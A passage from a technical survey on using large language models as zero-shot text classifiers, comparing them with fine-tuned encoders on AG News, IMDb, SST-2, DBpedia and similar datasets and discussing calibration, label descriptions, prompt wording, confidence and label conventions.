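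Calibration assumes that all labels should be equally likely when there is no text. This suits AG News, whose classes are equal in size, but if 90% of a company's reviews are positive, some preference for "positive" is useful. The empty input can also give a poor estimate of the model's bias. Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string. In a test on AG News with no examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 66.5% depending on the input chosen. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a failure on tasks with pairs of sentences. If both the question and the answer are "N/A", they match, so the model favours the label for sentences that go together.

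Calibration has had mixed results in more recent tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combined it with a correction for label length and tried it with five examples in the prompt. On DBpedia, macro-F1 rose from 83.4 to 92.5 for Llama 3.1 and from 67.7 to 91.2 for Mistral 7B. On AG News, it fell from 83.8 to 78.0 for Llama 3.1 and from 81.2 to 76.8 for Mistral 7B. The researchers argue that five examples can cover all four AG News classes but not DBpedia's fourteen, so little bias was left to correct on AG News. Their prompts omitted the list of labels, which an annotation prompt would normally include.

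*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examines cases where a model given labelled examples assigns one of two labels far too often. Contextual calibration repaired 6 of 12 such cases for Llama-3 and 4 of 7 for Qwen3.5. A case counted as repaired if each label went to more than 20% of the texts, so the model could still be inaccurate after the repair.

Users of closed models can estimate the bias only by collecting many answers at a high temperature, a method that *RBCorr* (2026) describes as possibly less precise. A clearer prompt is a more practical remedy for them.

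### Label names and descriptions

The AG News label "World" is a poor name for international news, since every story is about the world. Gao and colleagues tested the effect of teaching a model more about a class than its name. They trained RoBERTa, which classifies by filling in a missing word, on short descriptions of the labels instead of news stories. The descriptions for each AG News class included the label itself, three related terms, a dictionary definition and the first sentence of a Wikipedia article.

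| AG News class | F1 with label names only | F1 after training on descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| World | 61.5 | 81.0 |
| Business | 63.6 | 74.9 |
| Sports | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| Sci/Tech | 55.0 | 67.8 |

The World category gained about 20 points, while Sports, whose name already describes its stories, gained about 4. Before the training, one model had labeled a story about homeless families in England as Business and one about signs of change in North Korea as Sports.

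The World result is odd, because the researchers admit that neither the dictionary definition nor the Wikipedia sentence for "World" describes international news. They kept the flawed texts to show what a quick, realistic attempt would achieve. Some of the gain may have come from better recognition of Business and Sci/Tech stories, which would have led the model to put fewer World stories in those classes. The training set also had the same number of examples for each class, which would reduce a preference for particular words.

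Gao and colleagues also replaced the label names with invented words that had no meaning before training. The smaller RoBERTa then scored 77.3% on AG News, compared with 77.4% with the real names. The larger one scored 75.2%, compared with 79.4%. Label names therefore matter most when the model has no other information about the labels.

Descriptions have also helped models newer than RoBERTa. Walshe and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether a text belonged to a given class, using equal numbers of texts that did and did not. On AG News, adding a description of about 50 words raised accuracy from 76.2% to 83.4%. When they also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the description raised accuracy from 80.0% to 84.4%. However, Mistral had written the descriptions after seeing some training examples, so they may have contained hints about how the dataset was labelled. Even with the descriptions, Mistral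 still assigned many stories from other classes to World.

### Annotation guidelines as prompts

Many annotation projects already have longer descriptions in their guidelines for human annotators. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the guidelines for a collection of medical abstracts in which annotators had marked disease names. The model had to find the exact words and assign one of four categories, which is much harder than choosing a topic. Adding the guidelines to a short instruction raised its F1 from 0.36 to 0.46.

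The researchers then imitated the training of human annotators. GPT-4o labelled five documents, a program compared the results with the gold labels, and GPT-4o revised the guidelines to prevent the same mistakes. This raised F1 to 0.50. When a human expert made the revisions, F1 reached 0.58. Both scores were well below the lowest agreement between the original annotators, which was about 0.8.

The errors show why a clear description of a class may not be enough. The corpus labels "tumor" as a disease because the medical vocabulary it is based on does, and it abbreviates myotonic dystrophy as "DM", whereas GPT-4o treated "MD" as the abbreviation. A labeller can learn such conventions only from the guidelines or from examples. AG News has no comparable guidelines, so a researcher would have to invent a rule for stories that fit both World and Business, or infer one from the gold labels.

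### Retrieving knowledge about the labels

Long descriptions become a problem when there are many labels. Walshe and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on BANKING77, a set of questions from bank customers with 77 labels. The model's F1 was only 4.0 when one prompt described all the labels. It was 68.3 when they ranked the labels by similarity to the text and asked the model about one at a time until it accepted one.

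Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the work between two models in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*. A large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a definition and search keywords for every label, along with rules for telling similar labels apart. It does this once, from the label names and a description of the task, without seeing any texts. For each text, a search selects the 15 most likely labels and up to five rules, and a small model chooses the label.

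| Information given to the small model | Qwen3.5-4B accuracy | Ministral-3-3B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 label names | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| All names with definitions | 73.0% | 65.9% |
| 15 retrieved labels with definitions | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| 15 retrieved labels, definitions and rules | 77.5% | 73.4% |

On BANKING77, nearly all of Qwen's gain came from definitions and a shorter list, and the rules added only 0.4 points. Five rules picked at random lowered its accuracy slightly, to 76.7%. The weaker Ministral gained 5.7 points from the rules. The search also limits both models' accuracy, because it left the correct label out of the 15 candidates for 2.8% of the texts.

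GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86.0% accuracy when it labelled the texts itself, at a cost of $4.11 per thousand texts. The two-model system was 8.6 points less accurate, but it cost $3.40 to set up and then 6 cents per thousand texts, so it is cheaper for more than about 840 texts.

AG News has too few labels to need a search, but rules could reduce confusion between World, Business and Sci/Tech. A large model could easily write a sensible rule for a story like the one about GM, but the rule might not match the gold labels.

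### How much the wording of a prompt matters

Guides to prompting often recommend giving the model a role, asking it to reason step by step, or adding examples. McLaren and colleagues tested this advice on six open-weight models and four tasks: approval in debates among EU ministers, how close speeches about climate change make its effects seem, the tone of economic news, and the topics of speeches in New Zealand's parliament. They fixed the instructions and examples in advance, so they could not adjust the prompts to suit the results.

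None of the techniques helped consistently. Examples raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05 but lowered the averages of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two best zero-shot models, by about 0.04 and 0.03. On the climate speeches, Llama 3.1's F1 was 0.57 with the standard prompt, 0.23 when the prompt described the model as an expert political scientist, and 0.64 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. On economic news, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47.

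The climate figures are based on few texts, since only about 112 of the 1,037 sentences mentioned environmental effects and about 45 of those were used for the last question. The models' random sampling also adds some noise. The economic news set has 420 texts in two fairly balanced classes, so a drop of 0.24 there is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of model mattered more. Average F1 differed by over 0.15 between models, and a different model scored best on each task. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive. Still, a published score for one model and one prompt is weak evidence of how another combination would score, even on the same dataset.

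### Confidence as a guide to errors

If a model were less confident when it was wrong, researchers could accept the confident labels and have people check the rest. Cook and Song compared several ways of measuring confidence. The table gives averages for the same nine models and five datasets as before.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated after the label | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 |
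| Five-step scale, from "not at all" to "completely" | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Agreement among 10 sampled answers | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Probability of the whole label | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The label's probability did best, ranking the correct label higher about three times in four. Confidence stated in words did much worse, and confidence from repeated sampling was barely better than chance. The samples were drawn at a fairly low temperature, so many texts probably got the same label all ten times, whether it was right or wrong.

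Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and it can be low even if the scores don't separate correct labels from wrong ones. A model that reported 72% confidence for every text and was right 72% of the time would have no calibration error, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes. The five-step scale had the lowest calibration error in the table but a worse AUROC than the percentages. AUROC is the more relevant measure for choosing which labels to check.

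Some models did better than these averages. Qwen 3.5 9B reached an AUROC of 0.802 with an accuracy of 75.0%. Gemma 4 31B had the highest accuracy, 80.3%, but that configuration used confidence expressed in words and had an AUROC of only 0.642. Using label probabilities instead raised its AUROC to 0.775 and barely reduced accuracy.

Walshe and colleagues let their system leave a text unlabelled. On AG News, Mistral 7B considered only the two labels closest to the story and gave no label if it rejected both. It labelled 71.5% of the stories, with an F1 of 86.9. When it could go through all four labels, its F1 was 69.3. On a bank's internal data, the researchers stored a label only if repeated runs agreed. Going from one run to five raised F1 from 74.2 to 82.2 but cut the share of texts labelled from 47.4% to 35.5%. People would have to label the rest, which are probably harder than average.

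### Combining the labels of several models

Annotation projects often take a majority vote among several people, and the same can be done with models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tried this in 2023 with five open models on reviews and tweets in four languages. They compared a simple majority vote with MACE, a statistical method designed for human annotators. MACE needs no gold labels. It uses the pattern of agreement among annotators to estimate how often each one guesses, and gives more weight to those that guess less.

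Combined labels beat the average single model by 8.3 F1 points, but they beat the best single model in only 7 of 14 combinations of task and language. In English sentiment analysis, the best model had a macro-F1 of 0.553, compared with 0.495 for labels combined by MACE and 0.489 for labels combined by majority vote. Majority vote did better than the best model at guessing whether an English reviewer was young or old, scoring 0.590 against 0.516. Voting is most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best, though a small hand-labelled sample could often identify it.

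The five models are obsolete, and some were very weak, so their average was easy to beat. Stronger models may gain less from voting, especially if they disagree with the gold labels on the same stories, as the human annotators of AG News did. If the words "Go Green" led all five models to label the GM story Sci/Tech, a vote would give it the same label.

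## The measured gap on AG News, IMDb, SST-2 and DBpedia

Published zero-shot scores on these datasets are hard to compare because researchers use different prompts, test samples and measures. Valdes Gonzalez avoided most of this problem by running two LLMs and three encoders on all four datasets under one protocol. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the better of the two LLMs, came within four points of the best encoder on every dataset and beat it on IMDb.

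### One protocol for four datasets

Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), on each dataset's training items, and used a separate validation set to choose which version of each encoder to keep. The training sets ranged from 25,000 IMDb reviews to 560,000 DBpedia abstracts. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the same test items as the encoders, from a prompt alone.

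The prompts are short. The AG News prompt asks for the topic of an article "from the AG News dataset" and lists 0 for World, 1 for Sports, 2 for Business and 3 for Sci/Tech. It asks for only the digit and doesn't explain what belongs in each class. Valdes Gonzalez kept the wording the same throughout, set the temperature to 0, and ran each LLM three times on each dataset. The encoders were each trained three times with different random seeds. The table gives average macro-F1 scores, with the LLMs used zero-shot.

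| Dataset | Test items | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Best encoder | Claude minus encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 12,500 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 94.8 (RoBERTa) | +1.6 |
| DBpedia-14 | 7,000 | 96.1 | 98.8 | 99.4 (BERT and DistilBERT) | −0.6 |
| SST-2 | 10,103 | 87.0 | 91.8 | 94.4 (BERT) | −2.6 |
| AG News | 3,800 | 87.9 | 91.4 | 94.6 (RoBERTa) | −3.3 |

The small gap on DBpedia looks larger when counted in errors. Claude mislabelled about 82 of the 7,000 abstracts, BERT about 42 and GPT-4o about 270. On AG News, Claude's label differed from the gold label on about 328 of 3,800 stories, and RoBERTa's on about 204. Claude's kappa with the AG News labels works out at 0.88, compared with about 0.70 for a typical annotator in *NoisyAG-News*.

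The LLMs' scores varied by a quarter of a point or less between runs, but that only measures how consistently a model answers the same questions. The choice of test items adds more uncertainty, about one point either way on AG News and between a quarter and half a point for Claude on the other datasets. Claude's deficit on AG News and its lead on IMDb are too large to be due to chance, but its 0.3-point lead over GPT-4o on IMDb might be due to chance.

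The answer format may have lowered the LLMs' accuracy somewhat. Cook and Song found that using codes in place of label names reduced accuracy, although they tested smaller models on other datasets. The DBpedia prompt also mistakenly asks for "a single digit (0-13)", when plants, albums, films and written works have the two-digit codes 10 to 13. The models evidently used those codes most of the time, since a model that never did could not have scored above 71%, but the instruction could have caused a few of GPT-4o's errors.

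### The SST-2 test set consists mostly of phrases

Valdes Gonzalez's version of SST-2 includes phrases, so the scores are not for the 1,821 test sentences that Socher and colleagues set aside. The test items are almost certainly phrases from the original training set. This version has 67,349 items, as many as the SST-2 training file in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, and that file consists largely of phrases cut from the original training sentences. One of the two examples in the few-shot prompt is also such a phrase, beginning "of those unassuming films that sneaks up on you".

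The texts are also very short. By a rough count, the instruction takes up about 60 of the 73 tokens in an average GPT-4o prompt, which leaves about a dozen for the phrase.

Drawing training and test items from the same pool helps the encoders. The treebank has 11,855 sentences, so each sentence contributed at least five or six items on average. Valdes Gonzalez describes keeping class proportions equal across the splits but doesn't mention keeping phrases from the same sentence together. If the split was otherwise random, 70% of all phrases went into training, and nearly every test phrase had a longer or shorter version of itself in the training set. An encoder that had learned "sneaks up on you and stays with you" as positive would have little trouble labelling the longer fragment. The LLMs had no such help, so the SST-2 gap probably overstates the encoders' advantage on new text.

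The LLMs' errors on SST-2 were also very lopsided, as they missed far more positive items than negative ones. Valdes Gonzalez reports accuracy, average precision and average recall, which are enough to work out the errors in each class when there are only two. Positive items make up about 56% of this version of SST-2. GPT-4o must have correctly labelled about 99% of the negative items but only 77% of the positive ones, and Claude about 99% and 86%.

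Phrases taken from the middle of a sentence often express only faint sentiment, and the prompt offered no neutral option. The models seem to have labeled many such phrases "negative" when the workers' average rating was mildly positive. Much of the SST-2 gap is therefore a disagreement about the cutoff between negative and positive, which a better prompt could reduce with the same model.

### What examples in the prompt changed

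Valdes Gonzalez repeated the tests with one labelled example per class in the prompt. The table gives macro-F1 before and after.

| Dataset | Examples | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 2 | 96.1 → 96.2 | 96.5 → 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 87.0 → 90.5 | 91.8 → 94.4 |
| AG News | 4 | 87.9 → 89.7 | 91.4 → 90.6 |
| DBpedia-14 | 14 | 96.1 → 97.1 | 98.8 → 98.4 |

Two examples brought Claude level with the best encoder on SST-2. The gain came from positive phrases, where Claude's recall rose from about 86% to 92%, while its recall on negative phrases fell by about one percentage point. GPT-4o's recall on positive phrases rose from about 77% to 84%. On IMDb, where the models did not favor the negative label, the examples made almost no difference.

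Adding examples to the prompt lowered Claude's scores slightly, by the equivalent of about 29 stories on AG News and 31 abstracts on DBpedia. Each prompt used one fixed set of examples, and a different set might have reversed the result.

The Sci/Tech example for AG News illustrates the risk. It reports that Apple will open a second shop in Japan, which many readers would call a business story. A model could infer from it that news about technology companies belongs under Sci/Tech. That would help if the dataset usually labelled such stories this way but cause new errors if the labels were inconsistent, and one story per class isn't enough to show which is the case.

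### Why the gap differs between the datasets

IMDb reviews contain a lot of evidence of the reviewer's opinion. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 datasets without training them on the datasets' labels. Its IMDb reviews average 293 tokens, and its Rotten Tomatoes snippets average 26. Labels in both sets are based on the reviewer's own verdict. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight LLM, had a macro-F1 of 0.94 on IMDb and 0.86 on Rotten Tomatoes. Qwen3-4B scored 0.92 and 0.87.

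Length is only part of the reason, because IMDb also leaves out reviews with middling ratings, which can be harder to classify. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a RoBERTa sentiment classifier matched the star ratings of 17,012 app reviews 79.3% of the time, and most mismatches involved three-star reviews. Many of those reviews were clearly positive or negative in wording, so the classifier often classified the text correctly but still disagreed with the rating.

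The LLMs may lead the encoders on IMDb partly because BERT and RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at a time and so miss the end of a long review, where the verdict often is. The lead could not have been much larger, because even a perfect reader would be expected to score only about 97.5% given the known label errors.

DBpedia abstracts usually name the type of thing they describe. One example in the few-shot prompt nearly states its gold label in the opening sentence, "Malgammana is a village located in the Central Province of Sri Lanka." Judging by Claude's score, at most about 1.2% of the labels are wrong, unless Claude makes some of the same errors.

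AG News has only four classes, but they overlap, and the prompt gives no rule for a story that fits two of them. An encoder learns from labelled examples how the search engine usually filed such stories, but a zero-shot model must choose a class without those examples.

### The encoders' advantage comes from the labels

Valdes Gonzalez explains the AG News result differently, as a "systematic misalignment between generative prompting and fixed-label multi-class topical boundaries". In this account, LLMs do worse because they generate text token by token, whereas encoders are trained directly to separate the classes. But that should also put LLMs at a disadvantage on IMDb, where they did better than the encoders. It also doesn't explain why Claude came much closer to the encoders on DBpedia, which has fourteen classes, than on AG News, which has four.

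Two other studies allow a more direct test because they separate the type of model from its access to gold labels. Aarab's comparison includes DeBERTa, an encoder, trained only to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It can classify a story by judging which label description follows from it, without having seen any AG News labels. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an LLM, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 AG News labels. The table combines these results with Valdes Gonzalez's. The left-hand column and the RoBERTa score give macro-F1 as a percentage, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B score is accuracy.

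| Type of model | Without AG News labels | Trained on AG News labels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 83 (DeBERTa) | 94.6 (RoBERTa, 120,000 labels) |
| LLM | 85 (Qwen3-8B) | 93.3 (Qwen3-8B, 10,000 labels) |

Access to the labels adds 8 to 12 points, while the type of model changes the result by about 2 points or less. The test samples differ, but not enough to account for a pattern this clear. Generating text can't be the main problem either, because Aarab's test compared Qwen3-8B's label probabilities without having it generate any text.

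Gold labels add much less on IMDb. The same DeBERTa model scored 93 there without them, and RoBERTa scored 94.8 after training on 25,000. This would make sense if the labels mainly teach a model the dataset's conventions, since the border between Business and Sci/Tech in AG News needs much more explanation than "positive" and "negative" do.

Very simple models can learn these conventions, so a higher score than Claude's doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of news stories. Naive Bayes reached 89.1% on AG News after Sada and colleagues trained it on 10,000 labelled stories, better than most of the zero-shot LLMs they tested. The method may have had a slight advantage, because the search engine behind AG News also used naive Bayes to sort part of its feed. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 94% on the original test set for TinyBERT, a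 much smaller version of BERT.

The size of the gap depends on how many gold labels the encoder was trained on. DistilBERT scored 94.1 in Valdes Gonzalez's study, which used all 120,000 training stories, but 90.6% in Sada and colleagues' study, which used 10,000. The lower score is slightly below Claude's zero-shot score. Sada and colleagues write that DistilBERT's accuracy levels off well before 10,000 labels, but its higher score with the full training set suggests that it keeps improving.

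A similar dataset in French supports the same explanation. The labels in *FrenchNews-7* (2026) record which of seven editorial desks a publisher assigned an article to. CamemBERT, a French encoder, was 79.9% accurate on articles from outlets outside its training data, and the best of three LLMs was 77.8% accurate. The LLMs had definitions of the categories, and adding five or seven examples didn't help any of them. CamemBERT's advantage came from the Society and Economy desks, where a short definition is least useful for predicting which articles an editor would include.

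Convention may not explain the whole AG News gap. Training on labelled stories could also teach an encoder useful facts about news, such as which company names belong to which industry, but an LLM trained on a large share of the web should already know most of them.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

The idea of replacing annotators with an LLM is at least as old as GPT-3. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 label up to 5,120 training items from each of several datasets, including SST-2, AG News and DBpedia, with two to eight examples in the prompt. They plotted most of their results without printing the numbers, but they report accuracies of about 90% on AG News and 95% on DBpedia for the tenth of the labels in which GPT-3 was most confident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 now exceeds those accuracies across all the items, with no examples in the prompt.

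Wang and colleagues presented their study as a comparison with human labelling, but used the datasets' gold labels as the human labels. For AG News and DBpedia, this meant comparing GPT-3 with metadata. They concluded that GPT-3 was the better choice on a small budget and "human" labels on a large one. But a researcher with unlabelled news stories couldn't buy labels like AG News's, because annotators wouldn't reproduce the search engine's categories.

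At their prices, a million AG News labels would cost about $3,800 from GPT-3, with two examples in the prompt, and $110,000 from crowd workers. In January 2026, Valdes Gonzalez put the zero-shot cost at $276 for GPT-4o and $441 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $10 for an already trained encoder.

The table below gives zero-shot scores on AG News. The scores were measured in different ways, so only large differences between them mean much. Sada and colleagues tested each LLM on 500 stories, so their scores have a margin of error of about three points either way. The GPT-3 scores come from Zhao and colleagues' prompt, which doesn't list the labels.

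| Model | Study | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Zhao and colleagues | Accuracy | 43.9 |
| GPT-3 after calibration | Zhao and colleagues | Accuracy | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Aarab | Macro-F1 | 67 |
| Qwen3-4B | Aarab | Macro-F1 | 82 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | Aarab | Macro-F1 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | Aarab | Macro-F1 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | Valdes Gonzalez | Macro-F1 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Valdes Gonzalez | Macro-F1 | 91.4 |
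| gpt-oss-120B | Sada and colleagues | Accuracy | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | Sada and colleagues | Accuracy | 84.8 |
| Kimi-K2 (1T) | Sada and colleagues | Accuracy | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B) | Sada and colleagues | Accuracy | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Sada and colleagues | Accuracy | 89.0 |

The numbers after the model names are sizes in billions of parameters, except for Kimi-K2, which has a trillion. Scores rose steeply with size up to about 4 billion parameters and hardly rose beyond that. Gemma-3-1b scored only 36 in Aarab's test, but Qwen3-4B was within three points of models two or three times its size. Qwen3.6-27B did better than open-weight models many times larger. None of the open-weight models in Sada and colleagues' study is clearly better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

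Larger models also score higher on IMDb, but the scores level off closer to the maximum. In Aarab's test, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini scored 51 and 56 on IMDb, little better than guessing, while Qwen3-4B scored 92 and Mistral-Nemo 95. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only one or two points higher. Small models can also score poorly for reasons unrelated to reading. Mistral-Nemo scored 54 on the Rotten Tomatoes snippets but 94 or more on three other sets of reviews, which suggests that the prompt for the snippets or its answer letters caused the low score.

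Sada and colleagues attribute the low score of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to its training in reasoning, which they think makes it write too much about simple questions. That may have contributed, but the model also reasoned at length about Amazon reviews and labelled 98.0% of them correctly. All five LLMs scored between 97.4% and 98.0% on those reviews, which exclude three-star ratings, and between 83.2% and 89.0% on AG News. A model can reason correctly about an AG News story and still choose a different category from the one the search engine assigned.

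Sada and colleagues' headline result, that naive Bayes matched Qwen3.6-27B on AG News, needs a correction. Naive Bayes scored 89.1% on 2,000 stories, and the LLM scored 89.0% on 500. In a later experiment, in which naive Bayes passed its least certain stories to the LLM, naive Bayes alone scored 85.6% and the LLM alone scored 88.8%. If both figures are for the same stories, the LLM was about three points ahead. That gap would also fit the p-value of 0.07 they report for their comparison, since two methods with nearly identical accuracy would normally have a much higher p-value.

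On a sentiment task that the researchers considered less likely to be in the LLMs' training data, naive Bayes scored higher, 81.7% to 73.0%. The high scores on Amazon reviews may therefore be partly due to contamination, and the same could be true of IMDb.

*TEXT2GRAPH* (Sarcinelli and Marcacini, 2025) is one of the few studies to use the complete test sets of AG News and IMDb. It reports the scores only in a chart, but describes the comparisons in words. Llama 3.1 8B, working zero-shot on every text, did at least as well as a graph-based classifier trained on gold labels for a tenth of the texts (760 for AG News and 2,500 for IMDb). When the researchers trained the classifier on LLM labels instead, replacing the 8B model with a 70B version made no noticeable difference.

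*NEPSEE* (October 2026) compared LLMs, including the most recent models, with fine-tuned encoders on Nepali sentences that annotators had sorted into three sentiment classes. The prompt repeated the annotators' instructions, so the LLMs did not have to guess the labelling conventions. Without any training data, Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini models had macro-F1 scores between 0.882 and 0.896. Claude scored highest, 0.019 above NepBERTa, a Nepali encoder, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.015 to 0.051, so the two may be equally good.

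## Errors that persist in topic and sentiment labels

Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the gold labels on about 328 of 3,800 AG News stories. How a researcher should handle these mismatches depends on their cause. A rule in the prompt can specify which class takes priority when a story fits two, but no prompt can reliably make a model match gold labels that are wrong.

### Stories that fit two classes

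A report on a technology company's earnings is both business news and technology news. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) gives this example in its instructions to LLM judges, and tells them to be lenient when a story could reasonably fit several categories. Each AG News story has only one gold label, so a model that picks the other reasonable class gets no credit.

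The gold label is sometimes the less obvious choice. AG News labels the story "Internet patents sold at S.F. auction" as Sci/Tech, according to *ISBC* (2026). It gives the same label to an Associated Press story about the stock broker Charles Schwab and its rivals. *DiPT* (2024) presents this second label as an error and recommends Business instead.

*ISBC* also suggests where the classes overlap. It describes each story by yes-or-no features derived from a Qwen model's numerical representation of the text. Among 2,432 stories with features typical of Sci/Tech, 147 (6.0%) had the gold label Business, and their common subject was the commercial activity of technology firms. Among 1,568 stories with features typical of World, only 22 (1.4%) were labelled Business. *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora Using Density-Based Trees* (2025) found a similar pattern by arranging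 the stories in a tree by similarity. Business and Sci/Tech shared a branch, while World and Sports each formed a separate one.

There appears to be no published confusion matrix for a current LLM on AG News. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) provides the nearest substitute, F1 by class for five LLMs on 200 test stories. The scores below are averages over six prompts with zero to eight labelled examples each.

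| Model | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.8 | 95.8 | 80.5 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.5 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72.1 | 80.8 | 66.2 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 77.5 |

Dwivedi and Soni write that Sports was the easiest class for all five models, but Llama 3.1 8B did better on Sci/Tech. The Llama results are hard to interpret because some prompts made those models perform much worse. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, fell from 90.7 with no examples to 63.5 with two. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were steadier, and both did far better on Sports than on anything else. Each class had only about 50 stories, so the small differences between their scores on the other three classes mean little.

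F1 by class also doesn't show which labels the missed Business stories received. Dwivedi and Soni suggest World and Sci/Tech but give no counts. Their suggestion is plausible because human annotators confused the same classes.

Some of the apparent errors in that study were parsing errors. The first parser didn't accept variants such as "Sci/Tech" for "Science/Technology", and it failed to find a label in 19.5% of Llama 3.3's zero-shot answers. A more tolerant parser found a label in all of them, which raised F1 from 79.6 to 90.7. Counting the answers in which the parser finds no label is therefore a sensible first check.

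Leaving out the list of labels can reveal stories with two plausible classes. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024), a model given no list of labels classed an AG News story about Google's sale of shares as "Business and Economy (specifically, Technology and IPOs)". Comparing two models can also reveal such stories. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Text Classification in Political Science* (2024), one model labelled a BBC story about Yahoo as technology and another labelled it business. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, chose business, which was also the human label, because the story was mainly about competition and strategy.

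Running one model repeatedly can also help find errors. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, found that GPT-4's accuracy was 19.4% higher on texts that got the same label every time than on texts whose label changed. This is more encouraging than Cook and Song's near-chance result from repeated sampling at a fairly low temperature. But repeated runs won't expose errors the model makes consistently, such as always taking "technology company" to mean Sci/Tech.

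### Labels that follow a publisher's habits

A researcher can write a rule for articles that fit both Business and Sci/Tech, but this is harder when the label depends on which department of a newspaper handled the story. Most labels in *FrenchNews-7*, the French dataset on which the encoder CamemBERT narrowly beat three zero-shot LLMs, come from the section names in articles' web addresses, so the dataset measures this problem directly. Its test set has 300 articles per section, from four outlets. The table gives the percentage of each section's articles that each model labelled correctly.

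| Section | CamemBERT | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Small 3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 87.0 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 90.7 |
| International | 86.7 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 93.0 |
| Culture and leisure | 82.7 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| Sport | 86.7 | 75.6 | 87.0 | 88.3 |
| Science and technology | 83.3 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Society | 81.0 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 67.3 |
| Economy | 51.7 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 38.3 |
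| All articles | 79.9 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 77.8 |

Llama 3.3 beat the encoder on four of the seven sections but lost more than 13 points on both Society and Economy.

Economy articles were difficult for both the models and the human reader. Without seeing web addresses or outlet names, the human reader matched the label on only 22 of 40 Economy articles (55%), compared with about 201 of 230 (87%) in the other six sections. With 40 articles, the true figure for Economy could be anywhere from 40% to 69%, so CamemBERT, GPT-OSS and Mistral may be no worse than a person at recognising an Economy article.

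CamemBERT put 64 of the 300 Economy articles in Society and 37 in Politics. A hypothetical report on a strike over pension reform could reasonably go in any of the three. CamemBERT seems to have defaulted to Society for unclear stories, since about 178 of the 421 articles it put there came from other sections. *FrenchNews-7* doesn't report which wrong labels the LLMs assigned, but Llama's high scores on Politics and International and low score on Society suggest that it handled unclear stories differently from CamemBERT.

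A blind reading like this one is the best way to recognise a publisher's convention. If readers given only the text and the definitions miss a label about as often as the model does, the text probably lacks the information needed to predict it. Charles Schwab's placement in Sci/Tech may reflect such a convention. A news source could have treated discount brokers as part of the internet industry, which would make the label odd but not a mistake.

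### Residual classes such as "Unknown"

Many labelling schemes have a class for items that fit no other class. Meher (2026) found in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* that LLMs hardly ever used this class correctly. The study used a sample of 2,000 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database, whose coders assign each incident one or more of nine attack types. The table compares three commercial LLMs with ConfliBERT, an encoder trained first on texts about conflict and then on the database's own labels. The class shares are for the full test set of 37,709 incidents, and the other columns give F1 on the sample.

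| Attack type | Share of labels | ConfliBERT | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 35.9% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Armed assault | 25.5% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Unknown | 10.6% | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Attack on a facility | 10.3% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Kidnapping | 8.7% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Assassination | 7.4% | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
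| Unarmed assault | 0.8% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
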